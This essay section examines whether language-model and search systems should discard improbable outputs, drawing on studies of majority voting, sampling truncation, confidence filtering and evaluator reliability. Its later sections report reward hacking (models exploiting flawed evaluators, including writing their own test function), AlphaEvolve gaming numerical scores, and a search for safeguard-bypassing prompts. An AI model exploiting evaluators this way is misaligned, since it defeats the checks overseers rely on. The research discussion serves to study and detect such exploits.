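*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Each task was to write a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip) that was faster than a reference version. A 120-billion-parameter language model, further trained on similar tasks, wrote 64 kernels for each task. After automated tests removed the incorrect kernels, Barnes compared several ways of choosing one from the rest. On five tasks, each run twice, the least probable correct kernel beat the reference 80% of the time, the most probable one 50%, and a randomly chosen one 59%.

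Barnes attributes this to the model's probabilities reflecting how common a style of code is, since most code in the training data is not written for maximum speed. This is plausible, but the experiment is small. The gap between 80% and 50% comes from three of the ten runs, and chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about one time in eight. Across all 550 correct kernels, probability and speed were almost uncorrelated. When Barnes extended the comparison to 19 tasks, the least probable kernel won in six of the eight tasks where the probabilities of the model's solutions varied a lot, but in only three of the other eleven.

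Extreme improbability was no advantage either. The second most improbable quarter of the kernels had the highest success rate, 81.0%, and the most probable quarter had the lowest, 43.9%. The published averages imply about 47% for the most improbable quarter, so the results don't support a general preference for the strangest correct program. The more improbable half succeeded 64.2% of the time and the more probable half 58.1%. This suggests that, once an evaluator has removed the incorrect kernels, there is no reason to expect an improbable kernel to be slow.

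### Confident errors and hesitant correct answers

In the example, answer A is wrong and has a probability of 97%. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such high-probability errors on questions the model could answer. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again in different settings. In one version, the user wrote like a child working on a school project. In another, a student had to answer and needed only a pass mark. The models got some of the questions wrong in these settings.

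Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain. Training a model to follow instructions made the problem worse. About a fifth of Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version.

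For Llama on one question set, the confident errors in the two settings overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors, so these errors were not random noise. The percentages do not measure how common confident errors are in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions the model could answer and prompts likely to mislead it.

The same experiments produced many correct answers with low certainty. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also flag more of these correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues found more extreme cases. For 7.2% of their questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

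Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, write that entropy measures "fail completely" when a model repeats the same wrong answer with high certainty. They recommend checking the *expected calibration error*, which measures how far average confidence differs from accuracy within groups of answers given with similar confidence. This can show that a model is generally overconfident, but it requires answers already known to be right or wrong. It can't identify which of the confident answers is wrong, so it would not help a user who has just received A.

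### What the detectors were built to catch

Developers of these detectors can reply that they never meant them to judge discoveries. Farquhar and colleagues try to detect *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a different one in response to the same instructions. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, and say that their method does not guarantee factual accuracy.

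On this view, semantic entropy gives the right result for the 97–2–1 question. The score is low because the model's answer hardly varies, which means the answer isn't arbitrary. But a low score doesn't establish that A is true.

The reply also explains why semantic entropy is a poor fit for FunSearch. A winning program is arbitrary in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because another random seed would probably have led to a different one, but it isn't wrong. Semantic entropy measures only the arbitrariness, which is a useful sign of error on trivia questions because answers that differ in meaning usually can't all be right. A search for large cap sets has no single right answer, so variation between programs is little evidence of whether any of them is good.

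The defence is weaker for probability thresholds and agreement checks, because these evaluate a particular answer. Even if C were the answer to an ordinary factual question, the kind these detectors were designed for, they would still flag it and pass A.

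## What would be lost if improbable outputs were discarded?

Suppose a search generates two million programs, and only one is a discovery. A detector flags a million of them, including the discovery, and the search deletes every flagged program. The other 999,999 flagged programs deserve deletion, so the detector is right about 99.9999% of the programs it flags, but the search loses its only discovery. These figures are illustrative, although FunSearch did need about two million programs to complete the admissible set I(15,10).

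This loss barely changes the usual measures of accuracy. If the detector had flagged one more failure instead of the discovery, its accuracy over all two million programs would have been 50.00005% rather than 49.99995%. AUROC calculated on these programs would reveal the problem, because it would compare the one discovery with all the failures and be 0.5 or lower. But the usual test sets contain hardly any rare correct answers. Suppose a test set has 1,000 correct answers, ten of them rare, and a detector rates those ten below every wrong answer and the other 990 above every wrong answer. Its AUROC is 0.99. A researcher would have to count the rare correct answers separately to see that all ten were lost.

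The deletions would not save much money either. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) puts the cloud computing bill for FunSearch's two million programs at $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program. Deleting half of the programs before testing would save less than half the bill, because the language model would already have written them.

### Correct answers that lose the vote

Discoveries are too few for a proper test, so the best evidence comes from problems with known answers. Researchers draw many answers to each problem from one model and measure *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. They compare coverage with the accuracy of majority voting, which returns the most common answer and discards the rest. The gap is the share of problems for which the model produced a correct answer but majority voting discarded it.

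*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports a large gap between how often a model produced a correct answer and how often three selection methods chose one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, now an old model, generated 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from the MATH collection. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% with 100 answers per problem to 98.44% with all 10,000. The selection methods were a majority vote, a reward model (a network trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the success rate of the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

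*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that the vote picks the correct one approaches zero as the number of votes grows. In the earlier example with probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, C might win a vote among three samples by luck, but it has almost no chance of winning among a thousand.

Some of the correct answers among 10,000 attempts may be lucky guesses. To check, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier, grade-school problems and judged more than 90% of it sound. For problems the model got right at most 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 12 cases, excluding one problem with a wrong answer key. This suggests that correct answers found once in twenty attempts are usually well reasoned, but it is little evidence about those found once in 10,000.

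Later experiments still showed a gap with far fewer answers per problem. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers at a time from Qwen3-8B on 30 problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics contest. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) tested a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 441 hard geometry problems. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent contest problems.

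| Experiment | Answers per problem | At least one correct | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, MATH | 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% (the method that gained most) |
| Yue and Qu, geometry | 16 | 68.9% | 33.6% (majority vote) |
| Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024 contest | 8 | 61.7% | 44.6% (majority vote) |
| Ma and Zhang, 2025–2026 contests | 16 | 87.7% | 78.4% (majority vote) |

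In Ma and Zhang's experiment, the gap is only nine points. But when the vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 answers was correct in 43% of cases. In the other 57%, none was, so keeping every rare output would not have helped.

More sampling doesn't always make up for that loss. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of a set of very hard mathematics problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

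### How often is the rare answer right?

A rare answer is usually wrong. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) lists all the answers that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave in 200 attempts at one problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The model answered "1" 124 times and gave the correct answer, 601, once. Seven answers appeared exactly once, so a filter that discarded every such answer would have removed six wrong answers and the only correct one.

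The model rarely produced the correct answer, 601, but could identify it when checking solutions. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi asked the model repeatedly whether each solution was correct. The solution that reached 601 scored 0.98, the best wrong answer scored 0.76, and the solutions that reached "1" scored 0.36. Choosing by these scores solved 8 of 15 AIME problems, while a majority vote over the same number of attempts solved 4. Each figure comes from a single run, but the method also beat voting on all three larger benchmarks in the experiment.

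Yue and Qu looked directly at how a correct answer's frequency affects its survival. They trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct, and used its scores to weight the votes:

| Correct answers among the 16 | Weighted vote picks the correct answer | Highest-scoring solution is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 26.6% |
| 3 or more | 75.6% | 67.7% |

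The verifier's AUROC over all solutions was about 0.82, a respectable score from which one could not infer the 4.9%. Increasing the number of answers from 8 to 16 raised coverage by almost nine points but the weighted vote's accuracy by only about a tenth of a point.

Not all of these lost answers are lost discoveries. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 examine the reasoning behind 195 correct answers without telling it which answers were correct, and it rejected the reasoning in 181. Some rejections may be too strict, because about 12% of them concerned facts that the written description of the diagram left open. Even so, many of the correct numbers probably came with faulty derivations, so a filter that discarded them would lose correct answers, which matter in an exam, but not proofs.

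Some of the lost answers can be recovered. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model to read all eight solutions and write a final one. On the 2024 contest it reached 53.0%, which closes about half the gap between voting and coverage. Ma and Zhang had their models write eight programs per problem and replaced the voted answer if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 answers per 100 cases without making any correct answer wrong.

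Some discoveries recur in most attempts. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) describes a system that refuted a well-known conjecture about sums and products of real numbers in seven of eight independent trials. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved five of 68 open problems at least once, with a proof checker judging every attempt. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved two others in only one of three attempts each. A rule that accepted only results reproduced in most attempts would have kept the first two solutions and discarded at least the other two.

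### Filters that remove rare tokens

Many text generators already discard improbable outputs, one token at a time. *Top-p sampling* keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95, and drops the rest. *Min-p sampling* drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

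Suppose that A, B and C are single tokens with probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, and that C is the correct answer. A top-p of 0.95 keeps only A, because A's probability alone exceeds 95%. A min-p of 0.1 also keeps only A, because it removes any token with less than a tenth of A's probability, or 9.7%. Without truncation, 200 samples would have an 87% chance of including C at least once, but with either setting every sample would be A. Semantic entropy would then be zero, and an agreement check would give A the best possible score.

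The same arithmetic also gives a good reason to truncate. If 1% of the probability at each step belongs to nonsense tokens, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and one early in the answer can derail everything after it.

A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can sometimes pass the cut-off, unlike a move with that probability in the pruned Go program. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and in some places, such as the start of a surname, many of them are plausible. But the cut-off removes such an improbable token wherever the model strongly favours one continuation, which is where a surprising step in an argument is likely to come.

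Truncation removes a wording, but the idea may survive in other words. It is hard to tell from the coverage experiments how often the idea is lost too, because several of them used truncation. Yue and Qu sampled with a top-p of 0.95, so their 68.9% can't include any answer that the cut-off made impossible. Measuring the loss would require sampling the same model with and without truncation, on problems whose answers can be checked exactly.

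*Power sampling* is a gentler filter that sharpens the distribution without removing any outputs. It raises the probability of each whole output to a power above 1, then rescales the results. According to *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026), this can make correct answers more probable and still widen the lead of the most probable wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30%, one wrong answer has 40%, and thirty others have 1% each, and each answer can be worded only one way. Squaring gives the correct answer 36% and the leading wrong answer 63%. A single sample is then more likely to be right, but a vote among many samples is more likely to choose the leading wrong answer. For C in the earlier example, squaring cuts the probability from 1% to about 0.01%.

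### Stopping the unconfident attempts

Reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens per attempt, so abandoning bad attempts early saves a lot of computing. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use the model's own probabilities to decide which attempts to abandon:

1. The model completes 16 attempts at the problem.
2. For each attempt, the program finds the stretch of 2,048 tokens in which the model was least confident. It sets a threshold that only the most confident 10% of attempts would pass, or 90% in a more cautious version.
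3. The model starts new attempts, and the program stops any attempt that falls below the threshold.
4. The finished attempts vote, with more weight for the confident ones. The process ends when one answer holds 95% of the weight or after 512 attempts.

With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, the strict version generated 84.7% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 complete attempts, and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%.

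Fu and colleagues also applied the filter to attempts that had already finished. Keeping the most confident 10% raised accuracy in 12 of 20 combinations of model and contest, by up to 9.4 percentage points, and lowered it in the other eight, by up to 4.7 points. The average gain was 1.2 points. Keeping the most confident 90% changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction.

The swings were larger when they measured confidence as an average over the whole attempt:

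| Model and contest | Majority vote over 512 attempts | Weighted vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, Harvard–MIT 2025 | 69.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 74.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Harvard–MIT 2025 | 92.9% | 80.3% |

Each contest has 30 problems, so the drop in the last row amounts to almost four problems. On those problems the full vote had found the correct answer, and the filter removed too many of the attempts that supported it. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to the model's confidence in wrong answers. They report only net changes, so the rows with gains may hide losses too. For example, accuracy could rise by eight points if the filter corrected ten points' worth of answers and made two points' worth wrong.

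The answers lost in this way were common enough to have won the full vote, which the answers gained had lost. Filtering by confidence can therefore save a rare correct answer. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) gives an example from the 2026 AIME in which 12 of 16 attempts answered "1" and the other four gave the correct answer, 396. One of those four had the lowest entropy of all 16 attempts, meaning that the model was least undecided between tokens.

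A model can have high confidence at a step where an improbable token is sampled, because confidence and rarity are different measurements. Fu and colleagues calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its top few tokens at each step, regardless of which token is sampled. If the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token and the sampler picks a 1-in-10,000 alternative, that step still counts as confident. The score falls only if the model's later predictions are less certain.

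Other research suggests that the gains may not be general. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight open-weight models and five benchmarks, with eight answers per problem. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Fu and colleagues also found no gain from weighting without filtering, which left their average accuracy at 83.0%, so any gain came from deleting attempts.

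Althoubi also found that in Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the final answer was a sign of a correct answer when the model's reasoning mode was off, but of an error when it was on. A filter tuned in one mode could therefore discard mainly correct answers in the other.

*DeepPrune* (2025) describes a method that does select against rare answers. A second model compares unfinished attempts and groups those that seem likely to reach the same answer. Normally, only up to 20 attempts from the largest group are allowed to finish. This avoids generating many copies of the same reasoning, but it also stops a lone attempt that would have reached the correct answer. In the AIME problem whose answer was 601, a perfect grouping would have let 20 attempts finish, all answering "1".

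### Four places for a detector

What a wrong flag costs depends on when the detector acts.

| Position of the detector | What it can do | Cost of wrongly flagging a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| During generation | Remove a token or stop an attempt | The discovery never exists |
| Before evaluation | Delete a finished candidate | Nobody learns that it worked |
| After evaluation | Mark a candidate that already has a score | A misleading note beside a good score |
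| At reporting | Warn the reader | The reader doubts or rechecks a correct result |

In the first two positions, the detector's prediction takes the place of the test. Afterwards the test result exists. If the evaluator is an exact one, such as a count or a proof checker, a flag adds no information about whether the candidate passed. A system could still be built to delete verified results because of a flag, but that would mean trusting a guess over a check, and it would save no computing, since the test has already run. (Evaluators that make mistakes are a separate problem.)

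So only the early positions offer any saving, and a short calculation shows when it is worth having. Let g be the cost of generating a candidate, e the cost of evaluating it and d the cost of running the detector. The detector lets through a share k of all candidates and a share r of the discoveries. Without a detector, each candidate costs g + e. With a detector before evaluation, each costs g + d + k·e on average, but the search needs 1/r times as many candidates to find a discovery. The detector pays for itself if

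r > (g + d + k·e) / (g + e)

Take a detector that costs nothing to run and deletes half of the candidates, so that d is 0 and k is 0.5:

| Cost of evaluation compared with generation | Share of discoveries the detector must keep |
|---|---|
| One tenth | more than 95% |
| Equal | more than 75% |
| 99 times | more than 50.5% |

If FunSearch's tests take little computing compared with calls to the language model, FunSearch is near the top of this table, and a filter would have to be almost perfect to help. AlphaEvolve's longest evaluations, at around 100 hours of computing each, are near the bottom, where a filter helps even if it keeps discoveries only slightly more often than other candidates. Stopping attempts during generation also saves part of g, but r must still be larger than k. A detector that is more likely to flag a discovery than a failure never meets that condition, however much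 computing the tests take.

Nobody knows r for discoveries that nobody has made yet. Researchers could estimate it from the smaller improvements a search makes along the way, by testing a random sample of the flagged candidates and counting how many raise the score. The estimate could mislead if the final discovery is much stranger than the steps before it. Testing a random sample also keeps r above zero. If r were zero, as in the example of two million programs, no amount of further searching would produce the discovery.

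A search can reduce evaluation without a detector. Smith's system first runs each new program on four or five cases and sends it to the full benchmark only if it passes. An improbable program that works gets through, because the test measures only what the program does. *CodeEvolve* also runs every candidate, with limits on time and memory, before ranking it. It then sorts programs by features the user chooses, such as their behaviour or running time, and keeps the best one of each kind, so an unusual program can stay even if a more ordinary one has a higher score.

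When a task has no evaluator, the two later positions lose their advantage. A majority vote over answers to a word problem is both the detector and the final decision, so the answers it discards are never reconsidered. Most of the experiments on repeated sampling work this way, which explains how coverage can be 98% while accuracy is 41%.

### Filters that reject the familiar

Some evolutionary systems instead discard outputs that are not novel enough. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, rejects a proposed program if it is too close to those already stored. Smith lists this among the features that let ShinkaEvolve match or beat the best known solutions to several tasks with as few as 150 samples.

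A novelty filter is meant to avoid wasted tests. Suppose a model writes the same program in 20% of its attempts. Testing later copies adds no information, so the filter passes the first copy and rejects the rest. A probability threshold would pass every copy and reject a program that the model writes once in a million attempts, even though the rare program's score is the only one still unknown.

Novelty filters can lose discoveries too. Pelleriti and colleagues' runs showed how much adjusting a program's numerical constants alone can achieve. Two programs that differ in a single constant look almost identical, so a strict filter would reject many such improvements before testing them. It is unclear how much the novelty filter contributes to ShinkaEvolve's results. CodeEvolve's developers compared the two systems using the same language model and budget, and CodeEvolve found the better solution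 on six of nine problems, but the systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the filter's effect.

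## When the evaluator can be wrong, is the base model's doubt worth heeding?

Once an exact check has accepted a program, its probability under the base model no longer matters. Many evaluators are less reliable than an exact check, and a search keeps the outputs with the highest scores whether or not those scores are correct.

Suppose a search tests a million programs. One is a discovery worth 100 points, and all the others are worth 90. A bug in the evaluator adds 20 points to one program in 10,000. About 100 ordinary programs then score 110 and rank above the discovery. Testing ten times as many programs would produce ten times as many false scores. The problem gets worse if the search builds its prompts from the best-scoring programs so far, as AlphaEvolve does, because the model is then shown programs that exploit the bug and writes more like them.

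### The odds that an accepted output is correct

An evaluator's *true-accept rate* is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and its *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. How far to trust an accepted output depends on these two rates and on the odds before testing, meaning the number of correct candidates for each wrong one:

odds that an accepted output is correct = odds before testing × true-accept rate / false-accept rate

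Suppose one candidate in a million is correct and the evaluator accepts every correct candidate. If it also accepts one wrong candidate in 10,000, the odds are 1/1,000,000 × 10,000, or 1 to 100. Among a million candidates there would be one accepted discovery and about 100 accepted failures. Lower false-accept rates change the result dramatically:

| False-accept rate | Chance that an accepted output is correct |
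|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The "one in a million" in this example is the share of candidates that are correct, not the probability that the model emits a particular output. Suppose a tenth of the programs a model writes work, but no program appears more than once in a million attempts. Each program still has a one in ten chance of working. With the evaluator that wrongly accepts one candidate in 10,000, an accepted program is correct 99.9% of the time, not 1%.

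The false-accept rate also depends on where the candidates come from. A developer might test an evaluator on random programs and find that it wrongly accepts one in a million. The rate can be much higher during a long search, because a search that learns from the evaluator's scores soon produces programs unlike the random ones, including some that resemble earlier false successes.

### Scores that a search can exploit

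Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of evaluator critical and describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. It happened in their first experiment. They wanted a function whose smallest overlap with shifted copies of itself, over a range of shifts, was as large as possible. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring code estimated the overlap numerically. AlphaEvolve always eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and received an impossibly high score.

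Mathematicians had already proved that the true value could not exceed 0.411, so any higher score had to be an error. The best known example reached about 0.37. A false score of 0.38 would have looked like a new record, and the proven limit would not have ruled it out. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width.

An evaluator can also be wrong because it tests a condition at only some of the infinitely many points where the condition must hold. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks only whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, but it falls to −1 halfway between them.

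A search sometimes works better with a forgiving score than a strict one, and the strict check can wait until the end. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on distances rather than a count of touching cylinders. The distance score also rewards near misses, and the search was faster and more successful. To find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions, they scored arrangements by how much the spheres overlapped. Once the total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument showed that an exact arrangement existed. This raised the record from 592 spheres to 593.

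An accurate score can also mislead. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs from runs on programming-contest problems, using the contest's private tests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, so their gains on the public tests did not carry over. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

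Random noise alone can produce false gains. If 2,500 programs are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about 3.5 points too high. Averaging four measurements of each program halves this error.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, when they used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tried about 2,500 designs, and they believe that a large early improvement came mostly from lucky random starting values. The final designs also improved less on new data than the search's scores indicated. They reduced the noise by training each design several times.

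Late in the run, the best programs also began to contain strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues attribute these to a prompt that asked for a "crazy" idea nobody else would think of. The comments appeared alongside real progress, whereas the early gain was partly false despite looking ordinary. A program from the very end of the run had an error of 2.53% on test data, compared with 2.87% for one from early in the run and 3.53% for the starting design.

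The team found a real exploit in a separate search for prompts that could bypass a model's safeguards. AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successes. The team changed the rule to count them as failures. They also recommend monitoring metrics that the search does not optimize, because a gain that appears only in the search's own score is suspicious.

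### KataGo's blind spot

Go programs depend on a learned evaluator, and researchers can search for its errors directly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

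The opponent leaves a small group of stones that looks dead, lures KataGo into forming a ring around it, and then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. In one game described in *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, KataGo's estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. In another, KataGo had more than a hundred moves in which it could have saved the ring, and someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right replies.

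More search makes the attack harder but doesn't remove the error. The website lists five games with positions where KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that such programs have trouble evaluating groups that loop around and connect to themselves. These groups are very rare in normal games, so few appear in training.

From December 2022, KataGo's training included hand-written positions based on the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that the resulting networks never lost to the original opponent. They then trained new opponents against these networks and against two defences of their own. For the first defence, KataGo and its attacker took turns learning from each other for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different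 kind of neural network.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after training on newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new opponent beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. People can learn the newer attacks too. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the website, a Go expert used the attack that beat the May 2024 network to defeat the December 2023 network on the third attempt.

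Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against a known attack but hard to defend against every variation of it. In a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, KataGo's developer similarly argues that the number of different fights around a circular group is combinatorially large, and an attacker needs only one that works.

### From proof checkers to language-model judges

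The main types of evaluator form a rough scale, from most to least reliable:

| Evaluator | How it can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The formal statement may not be the intended one | A formula for the size of certain Kakeya sets |
| Exact count | The counting program may have a bug | The cap set of 512 points |
| Numerical score | Rounding, noise, or gaps between test points | AlphaEvolve's impossible overlap scores |
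| Learned value network | It may misjudge unfamiliar positions | Move 37, and KataGo's rings |
| Language-model judge | It may be inconsistent or misread the task | Labels for edits to programs |

The order can change in particular cases, since a good value network may be more reliable than careless numerical code. The most reliable kind of check is also not always available. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, another Google system, Deep Think, derived formulas for the size of the sets, and the researchers compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several cases. To be certain in one instance, they had AlphaProof formalize the proof in the language Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so the mathematicians checked the proof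 by hand.

Language-model judges are at the bottom of the scale, although they can be useful. Pelleriti and colleagues used one to label the types of edit in evolved programs. In a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched those of a human who could not see the model's labels in 74.5% of cases. This was a demanding test because an edit could have several labels, but a long search could easily exploit an evaluator that made errors this often. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited.

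The cap set and move 37 are therefore different kinds of success. An exact count verified the cap set, whereas AlphaGo chose move 37 using learned ratings and rollouts. AlphaGo's win and KataGo's later analysis support the move, but a win doesn't show that every move was good, and KataGo is another learned evaluator. Verifying move 37 would mean working through far more continuations than any computer can search.

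The less reliable the evaluator, the more it matters how likely an output was to be correct before testing. Suppose one in a million outputs is correct, but only one in ten million outputs of a certain type. If the evaluator's false-accept rate is one in a billion, learning that an accepted output is of that type lowers the chance that it is correct only from 99.9% to 99%. If the false-accept rate is one in a million, the chance drops from 50% to 9%.

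### When a low probability is a fair warning

There is a good argument for treating a low probability as a warning when the evaluator is learned. Such an evaluator has had the most practice with common outputs, so it may be least reliable on the ones the base model rarely produces. Improbable outputs may also be wrong more often to begin with. Suppose these rates hold for two groups of outputs, and the evaluator accepts every correct one:

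| Group | Share correct before testing | False-accept rate | Chance that an accepted output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outputs | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| Improbable outputs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% |

Even if an evaluator gave the same score to an output from each group, we could still be right to trust one and doubt the other. Part of this argument is realistic, since KataGo's worst errors involve rings of stones, which normal games rarely produce.

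But the argument works only if exploits are less probable under the base model than real discoveries, and they may not be. A model is *reward hacking* when it raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited such flaws in 0.6% of cases. That is 60 times the probability quoted for move 37, although it counts exploits of every kind, not one particular output. The rate was 13.9% for a version of the model that had undergone reinforcement learning. In a coding experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models from three families reached rates of 45% to 50% by the end of training. A probability threshold applied to such a trained model could easily pass an exploit and flag an unusual correct solution.

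Some exploits also begin with ordinary code. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict reward hacking before training starts, gives models programming problems and tells them that run_tests() will evaluate the solution. The prompt doesn't show this function, so a model can write its own version, which the flawed evaluator then runs. It isn't unusual for a model to write a function that the prompt mentions.

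The experiment labels every sample as an exploit, a correct solution or something else. Researchers could use labels like these to compare the probabilities that the untrained model gives to exploits and to correct solutions. If exploits were consistently less probable, even among programs of similar length, a low probability would be useful evidence of an exploit. If the probabilities overlapped, flagging improbable programs would mostly cause false alarms.

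A base model's doubt is also less informative if the model shares the evaluator's mistakes. KataGo uses one network for both its priors and its value estimates, and it trains the priors to match searches guided by those estimates. If the network misjudges a ring of stones, training on those searches passes the same mistake to the priors. AlphaGo's priors and FunSearch's language model were more independent of their evaluators, but neither predicted whether an output would succeed.

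Where improbable outputs do turn out to be exploits more often, the sensible response is to recheck them first, not to discard them.

### What a second check adds

In the earlier example, the evaluator accepts one wrong candidate in 10,000, and an accepted output has a 1% chance of being correct. If an uncertainty detector flags 90% of the exploits and 50% of the discoveries, an accepted output that it doesn't flag has about a 5% chance of being correct. Suppose the detector is replaced by a second check that accepts every correct output and one wrong output in 10,000, with errors unrelated to the first evaluator's. The odds that an output passing both checks is correct then rise from about 1:100 to about 100:1, or a 99% chance.

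*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compared such checks on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all of which a reward model had scored above 0.85. The reward model's average scores were nearly the same, at 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. A trained auditor that used the reward model's internal states separated the two groups best, averaging 0.89 and 0.21. These averages show that a second check can separate exploits from genuine answers with similarly high reward scores, but they don't give the false-accept rate used in the odds formula.

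A more direct check is to remove the flaw and test again. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as an exploit if it earns the reward only while the flaw exists. For example, when a prompt contains a hint that gives away the answer, the researchers swap in a wrong hint and see whether the model fails. This check works regardless of how probable the response was, but someone has to know about the flaw first.

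It is hard to get an independent check from a similar system. Wang and colleagues' opponent had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have since used the same kind of attack to beat several more. Another Go program is therefore a weak second check on whether a ring is safe, while a human amateur who would lose every normal game to KataGo could often see the danger.

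## Does an output stay improbable once the model reasons first or learns from the search?

AlphaGo's policy network gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A recent KataGo network gives it about 25%. An output's probability depends on the model's weights and, for a language model, on the prompt. Both can change after a search finds something, and sometimes while the search is still running.

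### Training the policy on what the search found

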